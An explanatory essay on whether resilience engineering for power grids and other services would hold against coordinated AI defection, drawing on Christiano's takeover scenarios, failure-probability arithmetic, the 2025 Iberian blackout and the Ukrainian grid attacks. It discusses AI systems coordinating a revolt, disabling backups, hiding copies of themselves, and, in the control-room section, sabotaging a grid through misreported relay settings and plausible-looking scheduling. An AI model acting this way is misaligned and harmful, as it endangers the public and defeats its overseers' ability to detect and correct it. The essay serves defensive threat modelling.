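# Would resilience engineering against random failure stop deliberate, coordinated AI defection?

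## Random faults, shared faults and deliberate ones

Resilience engineering means designing a service to keep running, or recover quickly, when parts of it fail. Power companies, hospitals, banks and water utilities do this by keeping spare equipment, dividing their networks into sections that can run alone, buying from more than one supplier and training staff to carry on by hand. In most of this work, engineers assume that nobody is trying to bring the service down. They plan for events such as a storm knocking down power lines, a pump wearing out or a digger cutting a cable. They call these events random faults, meaning that each happens by chance and makes no other failure more likely.

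AI systems now do a growing share of the work in these services. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter reported at least moderate use of agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own, and only one in five claimed a mature way of governing them. Coordinated AI defection here means many AI systems in working roles acting together, on purpose, against the people they work for. No society has been through it, so people have to use similar cases and some fairly simple arithmetic to work out whether spare generators and paper procedures would hold against it.

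### Christiano's scenario

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which AI systems run much of the economy and some of them seek influence for its own sake. Developers would have trouble weeding out those systems, because a system that wants influence has reason to perform well in training and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly and people would deal with it. For example, an automated company might run off with the money.

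Christiano argued that people would eventually reach a point where they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". From then on, influence-seeking systems could expect to gain more from a breakdown than from continued good behaviour. He expected the breakdown to come during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would malfunction in response to the shock and make it worse. Others would then meet conditions unlike anything in their training and fail too, while frightened people added failures of their own. Christiano doubted that unaided people could withstand this without a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

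Much of that cascade needs no intent. In a strained power grid, one overloaded line can trip and push its load onto the next. Deliberate defection adds a decision about when to fail, which depends on what other systems will do. In a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) compared the situation to a revolt or a coup. An AI system that misbehaves alone poses little danger, because other systems will oppose or report it. As long as a joint takeover would fail, every system does best by behaving. Once a joint takeover could succeed, there are two stable states: all systems behave because they expect the others to, or all defect because they expect the others to. A war, a few early defections that the rest read as a signal, or communication among the systems could move them from the first state to the second. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer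 defectors it takes to cause that shift.

A clean record is weaker evidence against deliberate defection than against random failure. A pump often shows some sign that it is going to fail, and a fleet of pumps shows many, but AI systems that behave well only because defection would not yet work show none. Christiano made a related point in his 2019 post: people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. In the talk he added that punishing small misbehaviour might teach a system to misbehave only when it can do so on a large scale.

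Christiano called his conclusions speculative, plausible at "tens of percent" rather than very likely. In February 2023 he also guessed that if every deep-learning system then in use had turned against people at once, people would probably have survived. That guess rests on how little people then depended on AI, so it becomes less reliable as that dependence grows.

### Four measures and the links they leave

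Resilience measures come in four main kinds. Redundancy means having spare components that take over when one fails, such as a second hospital generator that can power the operating theatres if the first one stops. Islanding means splitting a network into parts that can run alone, so that trouble in one does not spread. A town with its own small power station can cut itself off from a failing regional grid and keep its lights on. Vendor diversity means buying the same thing from several makers. A bank that leases data lines from two telephone companies still has one when the other goes down. A fallback mandate is a rule requiring operators to have a way to keep a service going, often by hand, when they lose its normal system. A regulator might require a waterworks to have someone on every shift who can open the valves with a wrench.

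Each measure removes one way a single failure could become widespread, but can leave others in place. The hospital's two generators may draw on the same fuel tank. The telephone companies' cables may lie in the same trench. The town's power station may need a signal from the regional control room before it can start, and the waterworks may have dismissed its valve crew years ago because the software never failed.

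### Failing together, in numbers

Suppose a service can run on any one of three suppliers and each supplier fails on 1% of days. The service stops only when all three are down. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, gives the general rule for two items:

Pr(both fail) = Pr(first fails, given that the second has) × Pr(second fails)

When one item's failure does not change the chance of another's, the failures are independent and their probabilities multiply. If three independent suppliers each fail on one day in a hundred, all three will fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of days, or one day in a million. The service would stop about once in 2,700 years.

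Real suppliers are seldom so independent. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because of something they share, without anyone intending it. Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. If two pressure sensors are mounted on a single tap and solids plug it, both sensors fail. The solids are the root cause and the tap is the coupling factor. Rausand describes looking for coupling factors as looking for similarities, and the usual ones include the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 United States nuclear reactor safety study, and warn that they can undo the effect of redundancy.

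The simplest way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from the shared cause. An analyst who uses the model also assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software maker's manual, sets out, that every component in the group goes down when that cause occurs. If p is the chance that one supplier fails on a given day and n is the number of suppliers, then the chance of losing them all is roughly

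βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a tenth of each supplier's failures come from a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The second is 0.009 cubed, which is less than one in a million and hardly matters. The service now stops on about one day in a thousand, or once in a little under three years. That is about a thousand times as often as before, even though each supplier is just as reliable.

| Number of suppliers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
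|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| 2 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 925 |
| 3 | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 999 |
| 4 | 1 day in 100,000,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |

Adding suppliers beyond the second gives almost no further protection. Making each supplier more reliable also helps less when their failures are coupled. If each failed a tenth as often, three independent suppliers would all fail together a thousand times less often, but three coupled ones only ten times less often. An operator would get about the same tenfold gain by keeping the same suppliers and cutting the shared fraction of failures from 10% to 1%.

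ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, another software maker's help page, works through an example with figures of this order. Two disks hold the same data. Each fails at a rate of 0.017 a year, and 8% of those failures come from overheating that makes both disks fail. If nobody replaced a failed disk for a year, the chance of losing both would be about 1 in 4,000 from coincidental failures and about 1 in 740 from overheating.

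The model tends to be pessimistic because many shared causes disable only part of a group. Shared causes can also act slowly. Rausand's example is damp air in a room full of gas detectors, which makes every detector more likely to fail but may leave long gaps between failures. An attentive operator would use that time to replace the first failed detector and dry the room.

An adversarial failure leaves no such gap unless the adversary is careless, because someone who wants the whole system to fail chooses the failures and times them. A common-cause failure happens only when a root cause occurs, such as the hot summer or the clogged tap. An adversary supplies the root cause and needs only the coupling factor. Suppose the three suppliers all install updates from one software company, and someone who can write those updates wants to stop the service. All three suppliers then fail on the day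 that person picks, so neither the 1% nor the 10% figure applies.

An analyst can still ask how likely it is that such a person exists, gets access and goes unnoticed, but cannot get the answer from the suppliers' failure records, which are the source of β. A shared weakness that no storm or software bug has ever triggered adds nothing to β, but an attacker may still find it.

The similarities on Rausand's list are easy to find in AI. An operator may run thousands of instances, or running copies, of a model at once, all with the same design and software. Three apparently separate suppliers may run agents of the same model lineage, meaning models that descend from one base model or that developers trained on one another's outputs. The extent to which models of different lineages also fail together has to be measured. The same arithmetic applies to the safeguards that developers put on AI.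 Dung and Mai discuss defence in depth, which stacks several imperfect protections in the hope that some will hold when others fail, and conclude that its success depends on how correlated the failures are.

### Ten substations and one fatal pair

Besides exploiting shared parts, an adversary gains an advantage from choosing its targets, even when those targets share nothing. For example, a region might have ten substations, which pass power between high-voltage and local lines. It can lose any two and keep its power, except for one pair whose loss would black out the whole region.

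Ten substations make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), so if losing one particular pair would bring down the grid, two random losses would hit that pair 1 time in 45. Double losses are rare, so a planner might well accept that risk. Even five random losses would miss the pair almost four times in five, whatever other damage they did. An attacker who knows the network and can disable two substations can hit the pair every time.

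As Rausand notes, many common-cause models assume symmetry, meaning that every combination of the same number of failed components is equally likely. That assumption fits ice storms fairly well, but it fails for an attacker who knows the system's layout and can choose which components to disable.

An attacker's advantage comes from knowing the network. An attacker who can disable two substations but knows nothing about it does no better than chance, succeeding 1 time in 45. If the attacker knows one member of the critical pair and guesses the other, the attack succeeds 1 time in 9. Keeping network data secret therefore helps defend against outsiders. It would do little against AI systems that run the substations, because they would need network diagrams and load figures to do their ordinary work.

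Extra equipment also affects random failures and informed attacks differently. Suppose the region strengthens its lines so that a blackout requires the loss of three particular substations. Three random losses would then cause a blackout only 1 time in 120, and the region is safer still because triple losses are so rare. The informed attacker still succeeds every time but has to disable one more substation. A third site may be a serious obstacle for a saboteur with a truck and a rifle, but it is hardly one if instances of one model control all ten substations, unless some instances refuse to go along.

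### Recovery without knowing the cause

Advocates of resilience have an answer that does not depend on these probabilities. A crew that can open valves by hand can deliver water whether the control software crashed, a criminal locked it or an AI system sabotaged it. Jackson makes this argument at the level of national policy. Most resilience measures do not require anyone to establish who or what caused an incident, whereas other tools of government may have to wait for that finding. Firms and countries can also adopt these measures themselves, without an adversary's cooperation.

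Jackson recommends that a household that lets an agent manage its money keep a second account the agent cannot touch, and that infrastructure operators keep older or manual modes of working despite the cost of maintaining them alongside automated ones. Jackson also wants firms to be able to disconnect from outside systems until an incident is over, and data centres to be able to stop one customer's AI without switching off everybody else's. Many such steps, Jackson adds, would bring benefits even if the AI danger never came, as some preparations against terrorism after 2001 did.

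Jackson wrote mainly with accidents in mind and deliberately set aside the most extreme scenarios. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers a hostile system and argues that defenders need not outthink a superintelligence, because they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. Gruetzemacher proposes that robots should stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure renews a cryptographic permission, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot skip it. Large power plants should also keep a physical shutdown that nobody can block over a network. These measures are meant to close the routes to takeover that would certainly work and leave an adversary with uncertain ones, such as persuading people. Gruetzemacher does not claim that they would make a takeover impossible.

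Resilience could also make it easier to stop a hostile AI system. Doing so might mean shutting down data centres, networks or even power, and leaders who expect mass hunger to follow will hesitate to give the order. Food reserves and spare power make that decision easier. Gruetzemacher thinks this could also deter a system from attempting a takeover, since it would be less certain of the outcome. That fits Christiano's picture of two stable states. If each AI system behaves because it expects a revolt to fail, then anything that makes failure more likely helps to keep all of them in line, so resilience would help even before an attack. But the deterrent has to be credible to the AI systems, and nobody has tested whether it would be.

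The claim that responders don't need to know the cause of a failure is strongest for the first hours of recovery. Jackson concedes that the later stages are different. A blackout caused by AI might look from the street like one caused by a thunderstorm, but there would be no fallen trees to clear. To finish the recovery, engineers would have to find the system responsible, shut it down, and then clean what Jackson calls "information debris" out of the power company's management software.

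Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from adversaries more sharply than the slogan about physical limits suggests. For accidents, the paper recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock exchange in a crash, which people can reset soon afterwards. They work because an accidental spiral dies out once somebody breaks the connection that feeds it. An adversary adapts, and may outlast the interruption. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that has hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that watches the news and reassembles the pieces when the emergency seems to be ending. Gruetzemacher concedes that this might need too much computing power. Even if the example is doubtful, a quick return to normal, which is desirable after a random fault, may let an attacker regain control of the system.

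### The adversary who starts with the backups

Opponents of the general case for resilience argue that anyone planning a failure will also plan to disable the recovery measures, either beforehand or at the same time. Attackers have already targeted grid backups in Ukraine and Poland.

Suppose a fault stops a service on one day in a thousand and the fallback works 19 times out of 20. Multiplying the two chances of failure gives a loss of service on one day in 20,000. This calculation holds only if whatever stopped the service does not also make the fallback less likely to work. That may well be true of a storm, but an adversary who can reach the fallback will disable it too, and the fallback will no longer make outages 20 times rarer.

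Christiano's 2019 post describes an AI-specific version of this. Once AI systems outpace people, the systems that catch misbehaving AI must also run on AI, so they can be corrupted in the same way. In his starkest case, military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. They respond in alarm, but their response runs into the same problem.

The value of a fallback then depends largely on whether the adversary can reach it. No software can turn a hand valve with a trained person beside it, although it may still be able to deceive that person. Software can reach a "manual mode" that exists only as a screen in the control program, however the regulator classifies it. Long dependence on automation can also weaken a fallback before any attack. Gruetzemacher lists the slow loss of human skills among the accidental ways to lose control of AI, and a valve crew that last practised ten years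 ago is a weak fallback even against an accidental fault.

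## The power grid and its rule for surviving one loss

Power companies plan for failure under a rule called N-1. A grid with N large parts, such as generators, transmission lines and transformers, must keep working after it loses any one of them. The remaining parts must carry the load without overheating or setting off further failures.

Operators have to prepare for the loss in advance, because when a line drops out, its current shifts to neighbouring lines before anybody can react. Suppose two lines feed a city and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. Together they could carry 2,000, but an operator who follows N-1 will send no more than 1,000 through the pair, since either line may have to take the whole flow.

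Control-room software checks for such problems by removing one part from a model of the grid, recalculating the flows and voltages, and recording any breach of a limit. It then puts the part back and removes the next. These checks may run every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI, the American power industry's research institute. If the model shows a problem, the operator starts another generator or redirects flows. After a real loss the operator does the same, so that the grid can survive the next one. In principle a grid can survive a long series of losses this way, as long as each leaves enough time and spare equipment to prepare for the next.

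### What planners have to simulate

In North America the rule has legal force. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that the US federal regulator approves. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001) requires planners to assess their grids in simulation every year, at peak and off-peak demand. For each failure, they must model everything that automatic equipment would disconnect before an operator could act.

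NERC also requires planners to consider more than one loss. They must study a short circuit next to a breaker that sticks, the failure of a protective device that has no spare, and the loss of two lines that hang from the same towers. The grid must stay stable through all of these without a cascade, and if a simulation shows that it wouldn't, the planner must draw up a plan to fix the problem. For rarer "extreme events", planners must study the consequences, but if they find a cascade, they need only evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful.

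| Event | What NERC requires |
|---|---|
| One generator, line or transformer fails | No cascade; apart from narrow exceptions, no cuts to customers beyond those the lost part served |
| A line or transformer fails, operators adjust, then another fails | No cascade; operators may cut off some customers |
| The same two fail before operators can adjust | Study; if there is a cascade, evaluate possible actions |
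| A whole substation fails, or a cyberattack succeeds | Study; if there is a cascade, evaluate possible actions |

Planners must make sure the grid holds if two transformers fail several hours apart, but they only have to study what would happen if both fail in the same minute. This distinction makes sense for random faults, because two unrelated transformers seldom fail within a minute of each other, but an adversary can choose when they fail.

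Regulators have added to the list as accidents have revealed shared causes of failure. In June 2023 the federal regulator ordered work on a standard for extreme heat and cold, which can disable many plants at once. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), a presentation from the Texas grid operator, describes the standard's purpose as closing a gap in TPL-001. Planners can base such a standard on decades of weather records, but they have far fewer records of coordinated sabotage.

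### Reserves, relays, islands and black start

All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe. If a big plant drops out, the others have to supply more power than their turbines are putting in, and they all slow down slightly. Reserve plants, which run below full output for this purpose, respond to the falling frequency by raising their output within seconds. Slower plants then take over so that the reserves are ready again. If frequency keeps falling, automatic switches cut off blocks of customers until demand matches supply, which engineers call load shedding.

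Protection relays guard equipment. A relay measures voltage, current or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker if the reading stays past a set limit for long enough. Most relays act only on local readings, so a relay can save a transformer from burning out but also disconnect a power plant that the rest of the grid needs.

Relays can also split a grid into islands. When generators in two regions fall out of step, relays open the lines between them, and each region has to run on its own plants. An island with too little generation, or with its voltage out of control, will black out even if the split worked as intended.

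After a complete collapse, operators must restart the grid without outside power, which is called a black start. Most large power stations can't do this alone because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. Many hydroelectric plants can, because a battery or a small diesel engine is enough to open the gates and let water drive the turbines. Operators use such a plant to energise a line, start a bigger plant at the other end and reconnect customers in small blocks. They build up several separate islands of working grid this way and then join them.

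### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire power supply. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts found that a series of technical problems had combined to push the voltage too high.

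Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the flow that charges and discharges the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing net work. Machines that absorb reactive power lower the voltage, while long, lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage.

About half an hour before the collapse, power on the Spanish grid began to oscillate. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces the first oscillation to a probable control fault at one solar plant producing about 250 megawatts. Following an agreed procedure, staff switched in extra lines, reduced exports to France and changed the settings of a direct-current link between the two countries. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled voltages down. These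 steps stopped the oscillations but tended to raise the voltage. The operator then ordered a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed before it was ready.

From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in under a minute. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to their output, whatever the voltage around them. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, worked out what this did. At a power factor of 0.98 the ratio is

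tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.203

so 500 megawatts less output meant about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power, less absorption. Just after 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation, along with another 165 megavars of absorption. The voltage rose again and pushed relays at other plants past their limits. Each plant that disconnected made the next disconnection more likely. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 megawatts. Three seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened, and by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada trip, the system was down.

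Most of the defences described above address a shortage of power, but this cascade began with excess voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a press briefing, reports that load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers can even raise the voltage, because it lightens the load on the lines. At 12:32, about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was unconnected, and staff, who had to connect it by hand, did not have time to do so.

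Red Eléctrica (2025), which had its own conduct to defend, said that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" and blamed power plants that had disconnected too early or had not controlled voltage as the rules required. ENTSO-E's panel found that some conventional plants had departed from the requirements and that many protection settings were wrong. But it also found that the requirements did not specify how fast plants should respond, and that Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, too close to the level at which plants disconnect. EPRI noted that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day recorded in 2025.

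Red Eléctrica admitted that its daily calculations had always assumed that every plant would meet its legal obligations, which may not hold when failure is deliberate. N-1 studies generally make a similar assumption, since the software removes one part from the model and simulates the others as behaving the way their owners have described.

### Bringing the grid back

Restoration began ten minutes after the blackout, and ENTSO-E's panel published its final report almost 11 months later. According to Red Eléctrica's (2025) timeline of the response, the Hernani substation regained power at 12:43 through the link with France. All the transmission substations in Spain had power by 4:00 the next morning, and the company had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00. This strongly supports Jackson's argument that responders can start work before anyone knows what went wrong.

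Spain rebuilt its grid from its links with France and Morocco, and then from its own black-start plants. Portugal began with two plants that started without outside power, and its links with Spain helped later, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the expert panel's factual findings. The first of the two plants took more than three and a half hours to start. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the European Union's agency for energy regulators, credits hydroelectric plants as well as the links abroad for the recovery.

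The recovery had weak points even without an opponent. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reported that some black-start units failed to start, some grid companies had trouble reaching one another, and a few areas waited up to 16 hours for power. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the final report called for compulsory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to a plant's voltage regulators or protection systems.

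An adversary could have attacked several of the things that the recovery relied on. The links to France and Morocco were the quickest source of power, and there are only a few of them. Someone in control of the substations at the Spanish end could have kept the breakers open, or opened them again whenever a line came back. This would have slowed the restoration but not necessarily stopped it, because staff could have gone to the sites and worked the switches by hand. The French links helped only because France still had power, since the split at the border had protected the rest of Europe. An attack that also brought down the French grid that afternoon would have removed this source of help.

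Hydroelectric plants are harder to disable. Water stays behind the dam whatever the software does, and a crew that can open the gates and control the turbine locally doesn't need the regional control room. But a country has a limited number of plants that can start without power from the grid, and their voltage regulators and protective devices may run on altered software. The small powered islands that grow around these plants are also fragile. A deliberate switching error that would barely affect a national grid could black out such an island again, and the crew would have to start over.

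The recovery also relied on intact equipment. The relays that brought the grid down had protected transformers and generators from high voltage, so crews mostly had to reconnect machines that still worked. An adversary who first disabled the relays, or reset them to open too late, might have burnt out transformers. NERC treats a large transformer as equipment that can take a year or more to replace, a wait that black-start procedures would not shorten, and it requires planners to consider what happens if a company has no spare.

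### Nine substations

In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US regulator that approves NERC's standards. Commission staff modelled the loss of important substations and concluded that losing nine of the country's roughly 55,000 on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout lasting weeks or even months. They listed 30 critical substations, and different sets of nine gave similar results. Attackers would have to strike in all three of the separate grids that supply the mainland United States.

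If nine of the 55,000 substations failed at random, the chance that even one of them would be among the 30 is about 1 in 200. The chance that all nine would be on the list is far too small for planners to worry about. As with the pair of substations in the earlier example, almost all the danger comes from the possibility that someone chooses which substations fail.

The Commission never published the study, so outsiders cannot check the many assumptions that a model of a national collapse involves. But a substation had already been physically attacked. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The local utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Metcalf therefore supports N-1 but also shows its limit, because the grid withstood the loss of one important site and nobody attacked a second.

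In the same month as the newspaper report, the Commission ordered NERC to write a physical security standard, and it approved the standard that November. Under the standard, CIP-014, owners of large substations must work out which ones could cause widespread instability or a cascade if lost. An outside party checks the list. The owners then assess how somebody might attack each listed station and prepare a plan to protect it.

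Owners make this assessment station by station. If the grid could survive the loss of any one of nine stations but not of all nine, none of them has to be listed. CIP-014 also relies on keeping attackers out, with measures such as walls, cameras and guards, and does not require anyone to build a grid that could survive losing the listed stations. These measures do little against an AI system that already has authority to operate the stations' breakers. NERC's separate cybersecurity standards are also mainly concerned with controlling who gets access.

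### Random and targeted losses in networks

Network theorists had described the difference between random failure and deliberate attack before the Commission did its study. In 2000 Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási published *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* in Nature. They simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In some networks they placed the links at random, so most nodes had a similar number. In others a few hubs had many links and most nodes had very few. They deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between any two nodes.

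In the networks with hubs, randomly deleting up to 5% of the nodes barely changed the average distance between nodes. Deleting the best-connected 5% roughly doubled that distance, and the network broke apart once about 18% were deleted this way. Networks without hubs broke apart at about 28%, whether the nodes were chosen at random or by number of connections. Albert, Jeong and Barabási found the same contrast in a map of the internet. It withstood the random loss of 2.5% of its nodes, but the average distance more than tripled when they removed the best-connected 2.5%.

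These figures don't apply directly to power grids, because electricity spreads over every available path according to the paths' electrical properties, rather than following the shortest route from node to node. A substation with few connections may therefore still carry a very large flow. In 2010, Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack tested how much this matters in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* For 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network, they compared two measures based only on the map of connections with the size of the blackout in a model of cascading failure.

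Targeted attacks did more damage than random failures on all three measures. But which attacks were worst depended on the measure, and in individual simulations the map-based results correlated only mildly with blackout size. Hines and colleagues concluded that relying on the map alone can mislead. The Iberian blackout also fits their warning, because the cascade spread through changes in reactive power and relay settings, which a map of the lines would not show.

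Their finding is reassuring about saboteurs who work from public maps, since they may well pick the wrong substations.

### AI systems in the control room

AI systems that dispatched power would know which losses would do the most harm under the day's conditions, because the routine N-1 check lists them so that the operator can prevent them. Albustami and Taha have designed a more detailed check for the kind of cascade that hit Iberia. It estimates how close each possible event would bring every relay to its limit, then looks for a quick action that would prevent the trips. On a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that set off a further trip within the time the relays take to act. A tool like this could make a grid much safer, but a defecting dispatcher could use the same results to choose where to attack first.

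Such a dispatcher might not need to break any equipment. It could schedule too few plants that control voltage, leave shunt reactors disconnected and wait for a sunny day with low demand. An AI system that planned maintenance could take several important transformers out of service in the same week and give a plausible reason for each. Systems at power plants could report one relay setting and use another, which would make the planners' simulations wrong. These actions would resemble ordinary mistakes. The Iberian investigation found wrong protection settings and weak voltage control that no one had intended. Investigators would have to look for a pattern across many companies, and ENTSO-E's panel had considerable difficulty even getting good data from some of them.

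The AI systems would still face obstacles. Different companies own the power plants, the transmission grid and the local networks, and neighbouring countries have their own control rooms. Defecting systems would have to act together across those boundaries, or control enough of one company that they didn't need the others. Human staff can overrule a dispatcher if they notice the problem in time, but in Spain they had less than a minute once the voltage began rising quickly.

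Human control may therefore be most useful in work done beforehand. Technicians can check relay settings on site and lock them against remote changes, and crews can practise starting hydroelectric plants with the network disconnected. These steps would not guarantee against a blackout, but they would make it more likely that the equipment survived and that somebody could restart it, the two conditions that allowed Spain to recover overnight.

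## Attacks on grid backups in Ukraine and Poland

Spain's crews were recovering from an accident, so nobody was working against them while they restored the grid. In Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in Poland in 2025, attackers broke into power companies' computers and also targeted equipment that staff would need for the recovery.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, about 225,000 customers in Ukraine lost power after attackers broke into three regional distribution companies, which carry electricity from the national grid to homes and businesses. The attackers struck all three within half an hour. According to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), this was the first power cut publicly acknowledged to result from a cyberattack. E-ISAC shares security information across the North American power industry, and SANS trains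 security specialists.

The attackers had apparently been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations with the companies' own control software. Opening a breaker cuts the supply but leaves lines and transformers intact, so staff can reverse it quickly if they still have control. To prevent that, the attackers wiped workstations and servers, which left operators unable to see the state of the grid. They also corrupted the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so operators could not close breakers remotely even after restoring a workstation.

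The attackers reprogrammed the battery supply at one or more of the companies so that the company's own buildings or computer rooms also lost power. They flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting outages. E-ISAC and SANS first thought the calls were meant to hide the extent of the blackout from the operators, but later thought it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers.

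An American government team interviewed staff at six organisations in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports the team's conclusion that the attackers wiped computers, corrupted substation devices and switched off backup power to interfere with the restoration they expected. The team could not independently examine the technical evidence, but documents and separate interviews supported the account. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

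The three companies used different makes of control software, but this did not protect them. The attackers didn't need a flaw in the software because they learned to operate each make as its normal users did. For the destructive part of the attack, they mainly targeted things the companies had in common, such as Windows computers. Having to study three products probably delayed the attackers by some months. An AI system that already ran all three for its employers would not have this delay.

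Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators restored service quickly by switching from the control software to manual operation, which in effect disconnected the infected computers from the grid. The attackers could then no longer open the breakers. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations for three hours. Customers in all three areas had power again within several hours.

The attack on the recovery tools left all three companies still running under constraints when the American team reported two months later. But their customers had electricity, and E-ISAC and SANS rated the event as minor for Ukraine's power system as a whole, because the outage affected few of the country's consumers and ended the same day.

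In 2016, CISA advised companies to prepare and practise plans for operating safely, or shutting down, on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Most contingency plans for a computer failure assume that the computer has stopped. A plan for coordinated AI defection would need the same assumption as CISA's, because the AI systems would still be running and giving instructions.

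### Ukraine, December 2016

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, breakers opened at a large transmission substation outside Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for just over an hour. Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, estimated the loss at about a fifth of the city's consumption at that hour.

In June 2017 the security companies ESET and Dragos published analyses of malware that they linked to the outage. ESET called it Industroyer and Dragos called it CrashOverride. In 2015 people had operated the breakers remotely, but the new malware could send the commands itself once someone had installed and configured it. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls it the first malware aimed at an electric grid and describes its direct effects as "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done.

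The malware's main component opened breakers. Another waited an hour or two and then deleted the files that engineers use to configure substation equipment, which would slow the recovery. A third could make certain protection relays stop responding until somebody reset them on site. A substation without working relays can still carry power but is not protected against faults.

Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, later argued that the relay component showed the attackers' real aim. According to SecurityWeek, he believed they were hoping for a wider outage and a destructive event. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a summary of a webinar on his findings, describes the blackout as only a precursor to a more ambitious attack.

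On this reading, the attackers expected the Ukrainians to respond as they had the year before. The breakers would open and cut the power, the control room would lose its view of the substation, and the relays would stop responding. Crews would then hurry to the site and restore power by hand, without knowing that the relays were off. If a fault or an overload followed, nothing would disconnect the equipment, and a transformer might burn out. The outage would then last weeks or months, whereas the actual one lasted about an hour.

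Under such a plan, the fallback itself would expose the equipment to damage, through the crews' own switching. The plan would also depend on some luck, because damage would require a fault or an abnormal current while the relay was disabled, but a hasty restoration makes both more likely.

There are good reasons to doubt this account of the attackers' aims. Dragos itself says that the attack on the relays failed as carried out, so Slowik had to infer its purpose from the design. *Modular ICS Malware* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2017) points out that neither ESET nor Dragos had specified whether the targeted relays were installed at the substation or whether the malware could reach them. The reviewers rated the malware's use in the outage as only "possibly true", three on a scale of five. Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding the malware, and neither company claimed to have worked on the response at the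 site. One of the three reviewers worked at Dragos and took no part in the rating.

The reviewers also thought that the attack might have been a test or a demonstration, which would explain why the attackers used only some of the malware's functions and struck a single substation. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone tried to destroy equipment in Kyiv that night. The malware's existence is much less doubtful, since the reviewers rated the two companies' analysis of its components as confirmed. Someone with access to a national grid had built a tool for disabling relays and packaged it with one for causing a blackout.

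That is enough to change how a careful company restores power, because crews would have to check the relays at each substation before closing the breakers and replace any that did not respond. Manual restoration would still work but take longer. In March 2016, E-ISAC and SANS had warned that the next attackers might look into protection settings, and advised companies to securely store known good copies of them. Malware called Triton later reached the controllers that keep an industrial plant from exceeding safe limits, so attackers were also interested in protective equipment outside the grid.

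Ukrenergo's chief executive believed that the attackers had chosen the substation because it was one of the company's most automated. E-ISAC and SANS had also noted that the distribution companies attacked in 2015 were highly automated, with systems that let operators open breakers at many substations from one place. Automation let the attackers operate equipment remotely, but they could not reach the parts of the grid that still needed a person on site.

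### Poland, December 2025

In Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, cyberattacks hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer attacks, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

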